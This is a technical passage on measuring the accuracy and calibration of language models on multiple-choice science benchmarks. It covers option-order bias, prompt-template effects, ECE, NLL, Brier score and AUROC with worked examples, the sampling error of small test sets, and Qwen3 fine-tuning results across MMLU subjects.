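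Much of this comes from a preference for particular letters. One ARC-Easy question asks what would be most useful at home in a power failure, and the right answer is flashlights and extra batteries. A version of Qwen3-0.6B with its weights rounded to 4 bits answered A in all four rotations of the options. Averaging each option's probability over the four rotations cancels this preference, because each option appears once in each position. After averaging, the right answer had the highest probability, at 38%, and the next option had 24%.

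Over all 1,200 questions, averaging raised the accuracy of the full-precision Qwen3-0.6B from 49.4% to 54.8%. For the 4-bit version, accuracy rose from 35.1% to 47.8% and ECE fell from 33 points to 9.

Part of an improvement like this can occur without the model getting any better at science. Suppose a model puts 70% on A and 10% on each other letter, whatever the question. It is right a quarter of the time, so it is overconfident by 45 points. If its probabilities are averaged over four rotations of the answer order, each option gets 25%. The overconfidence disappears, although the model's answers are still no better than chance.

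Option order also matters more on harder questions. Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, giving the models each question once in every rotation of its options. The more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the fewer of its answers changed, with a rank correlation of −0.95.

Part of this relationship is unavoidable. If a model changes its answer to a question, it must be wrong in at least one rotation. With *K* options and average accuracy *A*, the share of questions with changing answers therefore can't exceed *K*(1 − *A*). For four options, the limit is 20% at 95% accuracy, and there is no limit at 75% accuracy or below. But Ok and colleagues found that the relationship also held where the limit had no effect. Within a benchmark, the model mostly changed its answer when its top two options had similar probabilities.

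Reordering the answer options can change even strong models' scores on hard questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) describes tests of reasoning models on GPQA Diamond that varied the order of the options and the position of the right answer separately. Most of the changes moved scores by more than 5 percentage points, or about ten of the 198 questions. GPQA Diamond has no fixed option order, so two published scores for the same model can differ only because the options were ordered differently.

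### Changing the prompt template

The prompt template is the fixed text around each question, such as the instructions and the final "Answer:". Janeiro and colleagues cite Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark in which altering prompts without changing their meaning lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 12%. A new template can also change how often answers at a given confidence level are correct, which matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to accept.

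In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested this on ARC-Challenge with Qwen3-4B. The model answered only when its confidence was above a threshold, which they chose using questions with known answers so that at most 10% of the answers given should be wrong. They then kept the threshold and changed the prompt template, first to formal academic phrasing and then to a request for step-by-step reasoning.

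| Template and threshold | Questions answered | Errors among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal, default threshold | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning, default threshold | 67.4% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning, new threshold | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The old threshold kept the error rate within the limit under the formal template, but under the reasoning template the error rate was twice the limit. Out of 100 questions with the reasoning template, the old threshold accepts about 67 answers, of which 14 are wrong. A new threshold, chosen with that template, accepts 36 answers, of which about two are wrong. More than a third of the 31 answers that only the old threshold accepts (about 11) are therefore wrong.

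Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the reasoning prompt spreading the model's probability more widely. That would explain why fewer answers pass the threshold, but not why more of those that pass are wrong. Answers given with the same confidence must have been less likely to be right. They don't report plain accuracy or ECE for each template, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from the model getting more questions wrong.

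### Adding options or removing the right answer

MMLU-Pro questions are harder than MMLU questions and have ten options instead of four, so a lower score on MMLU-Pro doesn't isolate the effect of the extra options. The order of the options still matters when there are ten. In *ABCD* (2026), many models did best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order, and even small changes in the position of the answer caused large drops in accuracy. The models may be biased toward certain positions, as the paper argues, or they may have seen the questions in that order during pretraining.

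A cleaner test would start with ten-option questions and delete six wrong options from each. The deletions would have to be random, because removing the most tempting wrong answers would make the questions easier. Guessing alone would still change accuracy. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 64% with ten options and 70% with four.

A more drastic change is to remove the right answer. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the correct option in 13,346 MMLU questions, from all subjects, with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, GPT-4o from 84% to 58%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

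Sánchez Salido and colleagues treat the drop as evidence that models rely on memory, since a model can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer. But the change also makes the task harder. In the physics question about two wires, a solver who isn't sure of the method might still recognise 2.4 volts as plausible. With that option gone, the solver has to be sure enough of the method to reject the other three.

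Some models also seem to avoid choosing the phrase. Six scored below 25% on the altered questions, worse than guessing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%. One way to measure this avoidance is to use the phrase as a wrong option too, as *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) does. Fine-tuning models for such questions raised accuracy when the phrase was the right answer, but only to 57.7%, well below their accuracy on ordinary questions.

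Sánchez Salido and colleagues measured accuracy with and without an adjustment for guessing, but not calibration. Measuring calibration would have been useful because a well-calibrated model should become less confident when the right answer is missing. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model picked one of the remaining options with 95% confidence.

### Crossing wording with difficulty

If rewording hurts performance more on hard questions than on easy ones, we can't measure the effects of wording and difficulty separately and add them. A crossed design measures both together by testing easy and hard questions, each in two wordings. Navarro Carranza's results have this form, but only for accuracy.

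| Model and test set | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |

Qwen2.5-7B drops one point from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge and about six when the questions are reworded, so wording matters more for this model than the choice of set. For Mistral-7B, the two drops are about the same size. Rewording lowers Mistral-7B's score by 4 points more on ARC-Easy than on ARC-Challenge, but with 300 questions in each set, that difference could be chance. The two sets also cover the same school years, so they aren't a strong contrast in difficulty.

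SuperGPQA's physics questions would give a better contrast, because the dataset includes a difficulty rating for each question. A tester could take 400 questions rated easy and 400 rated hard, matched for length and number of options, then have each one paraphrased and use the same prompt throughout. Subject, source and format would then be the same across all four combinations of difficulty and wording.

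The difficulty ratings shouldn't come from the model being tested. Salem and colleagues set a threshold on an even mix of easy, medium and hard ARC questions, then applied it to a harder mix. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials when Qwen3-4B's own confidence defined difficulty, and in 31% when another model's confidence defined it.

A specialist should also check the paraphrases, especially those of hard questions, because technical questions are easier to spoil by rewording. If one hard paraphrase in ten is unanswerable, a model that had scored 42% could lose up to 4 points, and the drop would look like a special weakness on reworded hard questions.

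Here is an invented set of results, with the confidence gap in each cell.

| Questions | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62% right, 70% confident, gap 8 | 60% right, 70% confident, gap 10 |
| Hard | 42% right, 62% confident, gap 20 | 32% right, 62% confident, gap 30 |

In the top row, rewording alone lowers accuracy by 2 points. In the first column, difficulty alone lowers it by 20. Accuracy in the bottom-right cell is 30 points lower than in the top-left one, 8 more than the 22 expected from adding the two effects. Those 8 points are an interaction, meaning a loss that appears only when a question is both hard and reworded.

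The confidence gap splits in the same way. It grows by 22 points from the top-left cell to the bottom-right one, of which 2 come from wording, 12 from difficulty and 8 from the interaction. Difficulty lowers accuracy by 20 points but widens the gap by only 12, because the model's confidence falls by 8 points on hard questions. Rewording doesn't lower its confidence, so each point of accuracy lost to rewording widens the gap by a point.

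The interaction is the hardest part to measure. Suppose rewording turns 60 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right on the hard questions, and turns 20 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right on the easy ones. The standard error of the 8-point interaction is then about 2.6 points, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 questions in each row and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 5 points, and an 8-point interaction could easily be noise.

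## Turning answers into probabilities and scoring them

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities of the option letters come from these scores. The higher a token's score, the more probable the token.

### From option scores to a confidence

Suppose the scores are 4 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. To turn them into probabilities, the tester raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

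p(A) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.60 / 65.71 = 0.83

Option A gets 0.83 and the other options get 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so the model's answer is A and its confidence is 83%. Computing probabilities for the whole vocabulary and then rescaling those of the four letters to sum to one gives the same result, because the vocabulary total cancels out.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so 104, 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result. Doubling the original scores to 8, 4, 2 and 0 doubles the differences, which raises the confidence to 98% without changing the answer.

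Rescaling also hides how much probability the model originally gave the four letters in total. The rescaled probabilities can look the same whether that total was 1% or 99%, so the total is worth recording. A low total often means that the prompt didn't make the expected format clear or that the tester read the wrong token, which can happen because many vocabularies have separate tokens for "A" with and without a space before it.

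Every question should have the same number of options, because that number sets the lowest possible confidence. Yang and colleagues removed the ARC questions with three or five options, which were four of the 299 challenge questions and three of the 570 easy ones. A Bayesian adapter adds an averaging step. Samplawski and colleagues run the model with ten sampled sets of adapter weights, average the ten probabilities for each option, and then take the largest average.

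*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, uses multiple-choice questions partly because confidence has an obvious definition for them but not for free-form answers. The probability a model assigns to an answer letter can differ from the confidence it states in words or the confidence a tester estimates by sampling many answers.

### Expected calibration error by hand

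Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and compares mean confidence with accuracy in each bin. If bin k holds n_k of the N answers, then

ECE = sum over bins of (n_k / N) × |accuracy in bin k − mean confidence in bin k|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is right on six, with confidences of 97%, 95%, 83%, 70%, 55% and 45%, and wrong on four, with confidences of 93%, 75%, 65% and 30%. With five bins, each 20 points wide, the lowest is empty and the others look like this:

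| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 1 | 30% | 0% | +30.0 | 0.1 × 30.0 = 3.0 |
| 40–60% | 2 | 50% | 100% | −50.0 | 0.2 × 50.0 = 10.0 |
| 60–80% | 3 | 70% | 33.3% | +36.7 | 0.3 × 36.7 = 11.0 |
| 80–100% | 4 | 92% | 75% | +17.0 | 0.4 × 17.0 = 6.8 |

The ECE is 30.8 points. Mean confidence is 70.8% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by a confidence gap of only 10.8 points. The two figures differ because the model is underconfident in the 40–60% bin. In the confidence gap, that error cancels some of the overconfidence in other bins. ECE adds the sizes of the errors together, so it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

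ECE also depends heavily on the number of bins. With a single bin, it would be 10.8 points, the same as the confidence gap. Most papers on fine-tuning, including *Bayesian-LoRA* and those by Samplawski and colleagues, use 15 bins of equal width. With 15 bins, the same ten answers give an ECE of 41.8 points, because eight of the nine occupied bins hold a single answer. The accuracy in such a bin is either 0% or 100%, so it can't match any confidence in between.

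ECE doesn't measure whether a model gives higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that guesses at random can have an ECE of zero, for example by always giving 25% confidence on four-option questions.

ECE also doesn't measure how the model divides the remaining probability among the other options. Suppose a model always puts 60% on its answer, 38% on a second option and 1% on each of the other two. It is right 60% of the time, and when it is wrong, the correct answer is always one of the 1% options. Its ECE is zero even though its 38% and 1% figures are badly wrong. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) proves more generally that most of the calibration errors in common use can be zero for a model that is far from calibrated.

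### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other measures use the probability of every option and need no bins. For one question, they are

NLL = −ln(probability of the correct option)

Brier score = sum over options of (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The tester then averages over questions. In the example with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, if A is correct, the NLL is 0.19 and the Brier score is 0.04. If D is correct, they are 4.19 and 1.67. The Brier score can never exceed 2 for a single question, but NLL has no upper limit.

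This matters when a model makes very confident mistakes. In the ten-question example, suppose the model splits its remaining probability evenly among the other three options. Suppose also that its confidence in the wrong answer it gave at 93% rises to 99.9% and nothing else changes.

| Measure | Wrong answer at 93% | Wrong answer at 99.9% | Guessing at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 25% |
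| ECE, five bins | 30.8 points | 31.5 points | 0 |
| NLL | 1.19 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Brier score | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

One answer moves the NLL from better than guessing to worse than guessing, while ECE and the Brier score hardly move. Whether this penalty is too harsh depends on how the probabilities will be used. If someone will act on any answer above 99%, a wrong answer at 99.9% is much worse than one at 93%. But a single error in the answer key could also cause this change, so it is worth checking the few questions that contribute most to the NLL before drawing conclusions from it.

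NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. The two chemistry models from the earlier example are both 70% accurate, but one is always 70% confident and the other always 95%. If both split the remaining probability evenly among the other answers, the first has an NLL of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.48, while the second has 1.26 and 0.56. At this accuracy, a fixed confidence of 70% gives the lowest value on both measures.

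But both measures depend on accuracy as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% confident in every answer has an NLL of 0.43, and one that is 50% confident has an NLL of 1.24. So NLL may rise between school science and college physics just because the model gets more questions wrong. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) deals with this by fitting a line that predicts NLL from error rate, then looking at how far each model lies above or below it.

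Published Brier scores and NLL values don't always follow the same definition. *CALIBER* (2026) calculates the Brier score using only the model's confidence in its answer and whether that answer was right, which gives a score between 0 and 1. By that definition, the ten original answers score 0.26 instead of 0.61. Yang and colleagues define NLL as a sum over questions, but the values they report, mostly between 0.3 and 3.3, must be averages.

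### AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence.

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half of the ties) / (all pairs)

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones makes 24 pairs. Ranked by confidence, the right answers at 97% and 95% are each above all four wrong ones, the one at 83% is above three, the one at 70% is above two, and those at 55% and 45% are above one each. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 15 of the 24 pairs, which gives a score of 0.625. Random confidence would give a score of 0.5, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

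AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Subtracting 20 points from each one would change the model from overconfident to underconfident, but the AUROC would still be 0.625. A high AUROC helps a chemist who has time to check only 20 answers out of 100 pick the right 20. A chemist who wants to accept every answer above 90% also needs the 90% to be accurate. For this reason, *CALIBER* reports AUROC beside ECE and the Brier score.

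On easy test sets, AUROC can depend heavily on a few answers. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right makes only five mistakes, so each mistake appears in a fifth of the pairs of right and wrong answers that AUROC compares. If one mistake moved from the lowest confidence to the highest, AUROC would drop by 0.2. AUROC is steadier on harder sets but still imprecise. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the standard error for an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.05, using a standard approximation.

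### How precisely 100 questions measure accuracy

If a test's questions are a random sample of the possible questions, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on N questions is √(a(1 − a)/N). At 50% accuracy on 100 questions, about the size of MMLU's college chemistry or physics test, that is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side, from 40% to 60%.

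Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula and suggests printing the standard error in brackets under every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it makes intervals too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies treating an average as normally distributed.) In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the questions, also fell short of 95%.

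The 92.5% is an average over models of every accuracy from 0 to 100%, and the formula works worst near the ends. At exactly 50% accuracy with 100 questions, its interval contains the true accuracy 94.3% of the time, which is fine for most purposes. With 97 right out of 100, it gives an interval from 93.7% to 100.3%, though accuracy can't exceed 100%. For the same result, the Wilson interval, one of the two kinds that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. It takes no more work to compute, so there is little reason not to use it.

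Miller explains that comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise than comparing their scores on different questions. With two accuracies near 50% on different sets of 100 questions, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points. If both models answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 5 points. Two adapters trained on the same model usually agree even more. Suppose they differ on only ten of the 100 questions, with the first right on seven and the second on three. The first leads by 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the lead could still easily be due to chance.

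This method doesn't work for comparing subjects, because chemistry and physics have different questions. With 75 questions in one subject and 100 in the other, Qwen3-8B's 14-point lead in chemistry over physics has a standard error of about 7 points.

If a tester shows 300 questions in eight different option orders, the test still has only 300 questions, so the standard error formula has to treat the 2,400 answers as 300 groups. Miller gives a version of the formula for grouped questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it produced a standard error three times as large as the simple formula's.

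He also suggests averaging the probability of the correct letter instead of counting right answers. If those probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error on 100 questions would fall from 5 points to 2.9. It would fall less for an overconfident model, whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1. The average also measures something different from the usual score. It is the accuracy the model would have if it drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, so it can change when only the model's confidence changes.

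### What the plus-or-minus figures cover

Tables in papers on fine-tuning usually include small plus-or-minus figures, which readers could easily mistake for this kind of error. *Bayesian-LoRA* states that its figures are standard deviations over three training seeds. A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the questions. The figures therefore describe how much the score changes when researchers retrain the model and test it on the same questions, not how much it would change with different questions.

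The difference is clearest where the ± figure is zero. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B with Monte Carlo dropout scored 41.2% ± 0.0 in computer science. The four training runs got the same number of questions right, but with just under 100 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is still 5 points. Yang and colleagues report ± 0.0 for their Laplace method on all six OOD sets, but spreads of up to 3.2 points for plain fine-tuning. Those zeros look more like the result of a single run than perfect agreement between several.

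The errors from training and from question sampling can be combined. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 27.2% in physics over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The training error of that average is 3.5/√4, or about 1.8 points. The error from having only about 100 questions is up to 4.4 points. Squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a combined error of at most 4.8 points. More seeds would reduce the training error but leave the sampling error almost unchanged.

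### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Chance can push accuracy up or down, but ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as an error, in either direction. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has an ECE above zero on a finite test, by an amount that can be roughly calculated.

Take one bin with m answers, all with confidence c. If the model is perfectly calibrated, each answer has probability c of being right, so the accuracy in the bin varies around c with a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/m). The average size of a normally distributed error, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore about

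0.80 × √(c(1 − c)/m)

On a four-option question the largest probability is at least 25%. With 15 bins of equal width, the three lowest bins stop at 20% and are always empty, which leaves 12. If 100 answers are spread evenly over these, each bin has about 8.3. The quantity √(c(1 − c)) is 0.50 at a confidence of 50% and about 0.18 in the top bin, and its average over the 12 bins is 0.424. The expected ECE is then

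0.798 × 0.424 / √8.33 = 0.117

A perfectly calibrated model would thus average an ECE of 11 to 12 points on such a test by chance alone. The same approach gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so its ECE would exceed 16 points on roughly one test in 20.

The expected ECE is smaller if the confidences are close together. If all 100 confidences were 97%, it would be just over 1 point. But a calibrated model that gets half the questions wrong must have a mean confidence near 50%, so it can't give 97% to every answer. If it gave 50% to every answer, the expected ECE would be 4 points.

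The next table applies the calculation to other test sets, with answers spread evenly over the bins they can reach.

| Test set | Questions | Standard error of accuracy, at 50% | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* | 75 | 5.8 points | 13.5 points |
| MMLU college chemistry or physics | 100 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
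| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| SuperGPQA chemistry, ten options | 1,769 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

For OpenBookQA and ARC the last column is too high for a strong model, whose confidences will mostly be close to 100%.

After plain fine-tuning, Samplawski and colleagues' Qwen3-0.6B had ECEs of 26.5 to 37.9 points in the five MMLU subjects, far more than chance would produce. After temperature scaling, the ECEs were 9.7 in computer science, 12.2 in mathematics, 14.4 in biology, 15.2 in chemistry and 19.3 in physics. Only the physics figure is clearly above what a perfectly calibrated model might show by chance. Averaging over four seeds doesn't remove the effect of chance, because it raises the ECE in every run.

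ECE also tends to be higher on smaller test sets. Some of temperature-scaled Qwen3-8B's rise in ECE from OpenBookQA (500 questions) to physics (about 100) would have appeared even if the model were equally well calibrated on both.

Subtracting 12 points from every ECE measured on 100 questions would be wrong, because chance adds much less to the ECE of a badly calibrated model. It sometimes makes the gap in a bin larger and sometimes smaller, and most of the effect cancels out. If the true gap in a bin is 20 points and the standard deviation is 15, the average measured gap is about 21. So a large ECE on a small test is roughly right, but a small one may be mostly noise.

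### What statisticians have found about ECE

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to test for bias in estimates of expected calibration error (ECE). They took the confidences of a real image classifier and generated right and wrong answers so that calibration was perfect. With 15 equal-width bins and 200 answers, a million simulations still gave ECEs well above zero. They also found that the bias grows as true calibration improves. *Better Uncertainty Calibration* found the same pattern, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) repeats the warning that this makes measured improvements in calibration unreliable.

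Binning can also bias the estimated calibration error downward, because overconfident and underconfident answers in a wide bin can cancel out. With unlimited data, this is the only error left. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies both biases together. Using more bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer answers in each, so the chance error grows. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* adds that the upward bias depends on the model's accuracy, which complicates comparisons between easy and hard subjects.

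Roelofs and colleagues also examined how much miscalibration a test can detect. With fewer than 500 answers, the test reliably detected only miscalibration above 10 points, and detecting 2 points required more than 10,000 answers. They measured calibration error with squared gaps, so these numbers don't apply exactly to the usual ECE. Still, a claim that one method's ECE is 2 points lower than another's on 100 physics questions deserves very little weight.

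### Better ways to measure calibration on small sets

The easiest change is to use bins with equal numbers of answers. Fine-tuned models give most of their answers with near 100% confidence, so equal-width bins leave one crowded bin and several with one or two answers. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, every binned measure they tried had less bias with equal-count bins. *AssertBench* (2025) uses 50 answers per bin. On a 100-question test, that would leave two bins, which lowers the chance error to about 5 points but can hide a lot of miscalibration within each bin.

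Roelofs and colleagues propose a method called the sweep for choosing the number of bins. It starts with one equal-count bin and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher one. With the ten answers from before, two bins of five each have 60% accuracy, so the sweep continues. Three bins hold three, three and four answers, and accuracy falls from 67% in the lowest bin to 33% in the next, so the sweep settles on two bins. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in those two bins are 7.0 and 28.6 points, which gives an ECE of 17.8, compared with 41.8 for 15 equal-width bins.

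A debiased estimator instead subtracts the expected noise from each bin. For example, with squared gaps, suppose a bin has ten answers with a mean confidence of 80%, and six are right. The gap is 0.20 and its square is 0.04. Subtracting the estimated variance of the accuracy, 0.6 × 0.4/9 = 0.027, leaves 0.013. The square root of that is about 0.12, so the estimated gap is about 12 points instead of 20. Roelofs and colleagues found that this method works better than the sweep for perfectly calibrated models but worse for realistic ones, especially on small samples.

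A third approach replaces bins with a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence. The version that Roelofs and colleagues tested had the least bias when calibration was perfect, but the most with realistic models. This method is hard to recommend because nobody knows beforehand which kind of model they have.

Bootstrap intervals show how much an ECE would vary across different samples of questions. For a 100-question test, the tester draws 100 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and computes the ECE. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. But every resample has the same upward bias as the original, and the repeated questions add more bias. So an interval from 9 to 19 points doesn't rule out perfect calibration, even though it excludes zero.

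To check for that, the tester can keep the model's actual confidences and simulate the results. An answer with 83% confidence counts as right in 83% of simulations, whether or not the model actually got it right. Several thousand simulations show what ECEs a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same confidences and bins. For the ten answers in five bins, such a model would average 19.8 points, about two thirds of the measured 30.8. The simulation takes a few lines of code and removes the need to assume that answers are spread evenly.

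For a test of 100 questions, the confidence gap is often more informative than ECE. The gap is a plain average, so it has no upward bias, and it shows the direction of the error. If a model is 70% confident on average and 50% accurate, the gap is 20 points with a standard error of about 5, which is clear evidence of overconfidence. The gap can miss errors that cancel out, so it needs to be reported with NLL or the Brier score. Those are also averages over questions, so Miller's paired comparison works for them. For the Brier score, it takes the difference between two methods' scores on each question, then computes the mean and standard error of those differences. ECE has no value for a single question, so comparing two methods on it requires resampling.

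## How accuracy and calibration come apart across science subjects

When a fine-tuned model moves from school science to college physics, its accuracy usually falls much more than its confidence, so it becomes more overconfident even though its confidence has dropped. For example, if accuracy drops from 90% to 60% and mean confidence drops from 95% to 85%, the gap between them grows from 5 points to 25.

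### Why ECE is never smaller than the gap

Let bin k hold a share w_k of the answers, with mean confidence c_k and accuracy a_k. Then

|mean confidence − accuracy| = |sum over bins of w_k × (c_k − a_k)|

≤ sum over bins of w_k × |c_k − a_k| = ECE

The first line holds because overall confidence and accuracy are weighted averages of the bin values. The second line holds because positive and negative gaps cancel in a plain sum but not in a sum of their absolute values. The two sides are equal when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign.

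Many papers publish accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) but not mean confidence. Readers can use those two figures to find an upper limit for mean confidence, which is at most accuracy plus ECE and equals that sum when every bin is overconfident.

A model's overconfidence can't exceed its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. A model that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, which is 5 points if it gets 95% of the questions right and 35 points if it gets 65% right.

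### Five model sizes on five subjects

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on OpenBookQA, then tested them on OpenBookQA's held-out questions and on five MMLU-Redux 2.0 subjects. The table shows results for plain fine-tuning, averaged over four training runs. Each cell lists accuracy, then ECE in points.

| Test set | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
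|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 69.5% / 20.9 | 81.9% / 10.5 | 91.2% / 7.3 | 92.4% / 5.6 | 94.6% / 4.6 |
| Biology | 48.7% / 33.7 | 56.4% / 28.0 | 84.2% / 12.2 | 83.4% / 11.6 | 87.8% / 10.4 |
| Computer science | 42.3% / 27.6 | 50.5% / 22.9 | 64.7% / 27.5 | 67.8% / 22.4 | 74.0% / 18.3 |
| Chemistry | 46.0% / 26.5 | 52.7% / 21.0 | 66.3% / 24.1 | 71.3% / 18.2 | 68.7% / 24.4 |
| Mathematics | 34.8% / 27.1 | 40.4% / 21.2 | 51.5% / 36.0 | 58.1% / 25.6 | 68.2% / 23.4 |
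| Physics | 27.2% / 37.9 | 45.3% / 25.6 | 59.7% / 28.5 | 57.3% / 31.0 | 66.5% / 27.4 |

From the smallest model to the largest, chemistry accuracy rises by 23 points, but ECE falls only from 26.5 to 24.4. On OpenBookQA, ECE falls from 20.9 to 4.6. Someone who measured calibration only on OpenBookQA would conclude that using a larger model nearly eliminates miscalibration.

The smallest and largest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-14B, have almost the same ECE in chemistry, but for different reasons. If every bin is overconfident, Qwen3-0.6B's mean confidence falls by about 18 points, from 90.4% on OpenBookQA's school science questions to 72.5% in chemistry. Its accuracy falls by 23.5 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows by less than 6 points. Most of its overconfidence in chemistry was already present on school science. Qwen3-14B has a small gap on school science, but its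 confidence hardly falls when the questions get harder.

In biology, by contrast, ECE fell by 23 points from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy rose by 39 points, but confidence could rise by only about 16 because, on the same assumption, it was already 82% in the smallest model.

The most extreme case is in physics, where Qwen3-0.6B scored 27.2%, about what guessing would give, while its mean confidence may have been as high as 65%.

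### Qwen3-14B in chemistry

The next table covers only the largest model. The fifth column is accuracy plus ECE.

| Test set | Accuracy | Error rate | ECE (points) | Highest possible mean confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 94.6% | 5.4% | 4.6 | 99.2% | 0.28 |
| Biology | 87.8% | 12.2% | 10.4 | 98.2% | 0.56 |
| Computer science | 74.0% | 26.0% | 18.3 | 92.3% | 1.17 |
| Chemistry | 68.7% | 31.3% | 24.4 | 93.1% | 1.48 |
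| Mathematics | 68.2% | 31.8% | 23.4 | 91.6% | 1.52 |
| Physics | 66.5% | 33.5% | 27.4 | 93.9% | 1.56 |

Accuracy fell by 25.9 points from OpenBookQA to chemistry. If every bin is overconfident, mean confidence fell by only 6.1 points, from 99.2% to 93.1%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.6 to 24.4 points. Mean confidence of 93.1% corresponds to about 70 correct answers on the 75 chemistry questions, but the model averaged about 52.

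With so few questions, one or two bins could easily be underconfident by chance, which would put mean confidence below 93.1%. If such bins contributed 3 of the 24.4 points and overconfident bins the other 21.4, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy would be 18.4 points (21.4 − 3). Mean confidence would then be 87.1%, a fall of about 12 points, which is still less than half the fall in accuracy.

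The low ECE on OpenBookQA also looks less impressive beside the error rate. An overconfident model with 94.6% accuracy can't have an ECE above 5.4 points, and this model's is 4.6, or 85% of the maximum. In chemistry, its ECE is 24.4 out of a possible 31.3, or 78%. The model is about as overconfident on school science as its accuracy allows, and its ECE is low there because it makes few mistakes.

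The results are even worse when measured by NLL. In chemistry, mathematics and physics, Qwen3-14B's NLL is higher than the 1.39 expected from guessing, although the model answers about two thirds of those questions correctly. Qwen3-1.7B has a lower chemistry NLL (1.14) with only 52.7% accuracy. That comparison is fragile because a handful of very confident errors among 75 questions could explain the difference.

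### Which differences are larger than the noise

With 75 to 100 questions per subject, the MMLU tests can establish the large differences in these tables and not much else.

Qwen3-14B's accuracy falls 25.9 points from OpenBookQA to chemistry, with a standard error of about 5.5 points, so chance can't explain the drop. The 22.7-point rise in chemistry accuracy from the smallest model to the largest is also too big to attribute to chance. Its standard error is about 8 points, before accounting for the extra precision from testing both models on the same questions.

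The data can't show whether calibration in chemistry improved with size, although the measured ECE changed by only 2.1 points. If every bin is overconfident, ECE has about the same sampling error as accuracy, which is between 5 and 6 points here. The measured change is therefore compatible with no true change, or with a true improvement or deterioration of 10 points. Biology's improvement of 23 points is about four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to sampling error.

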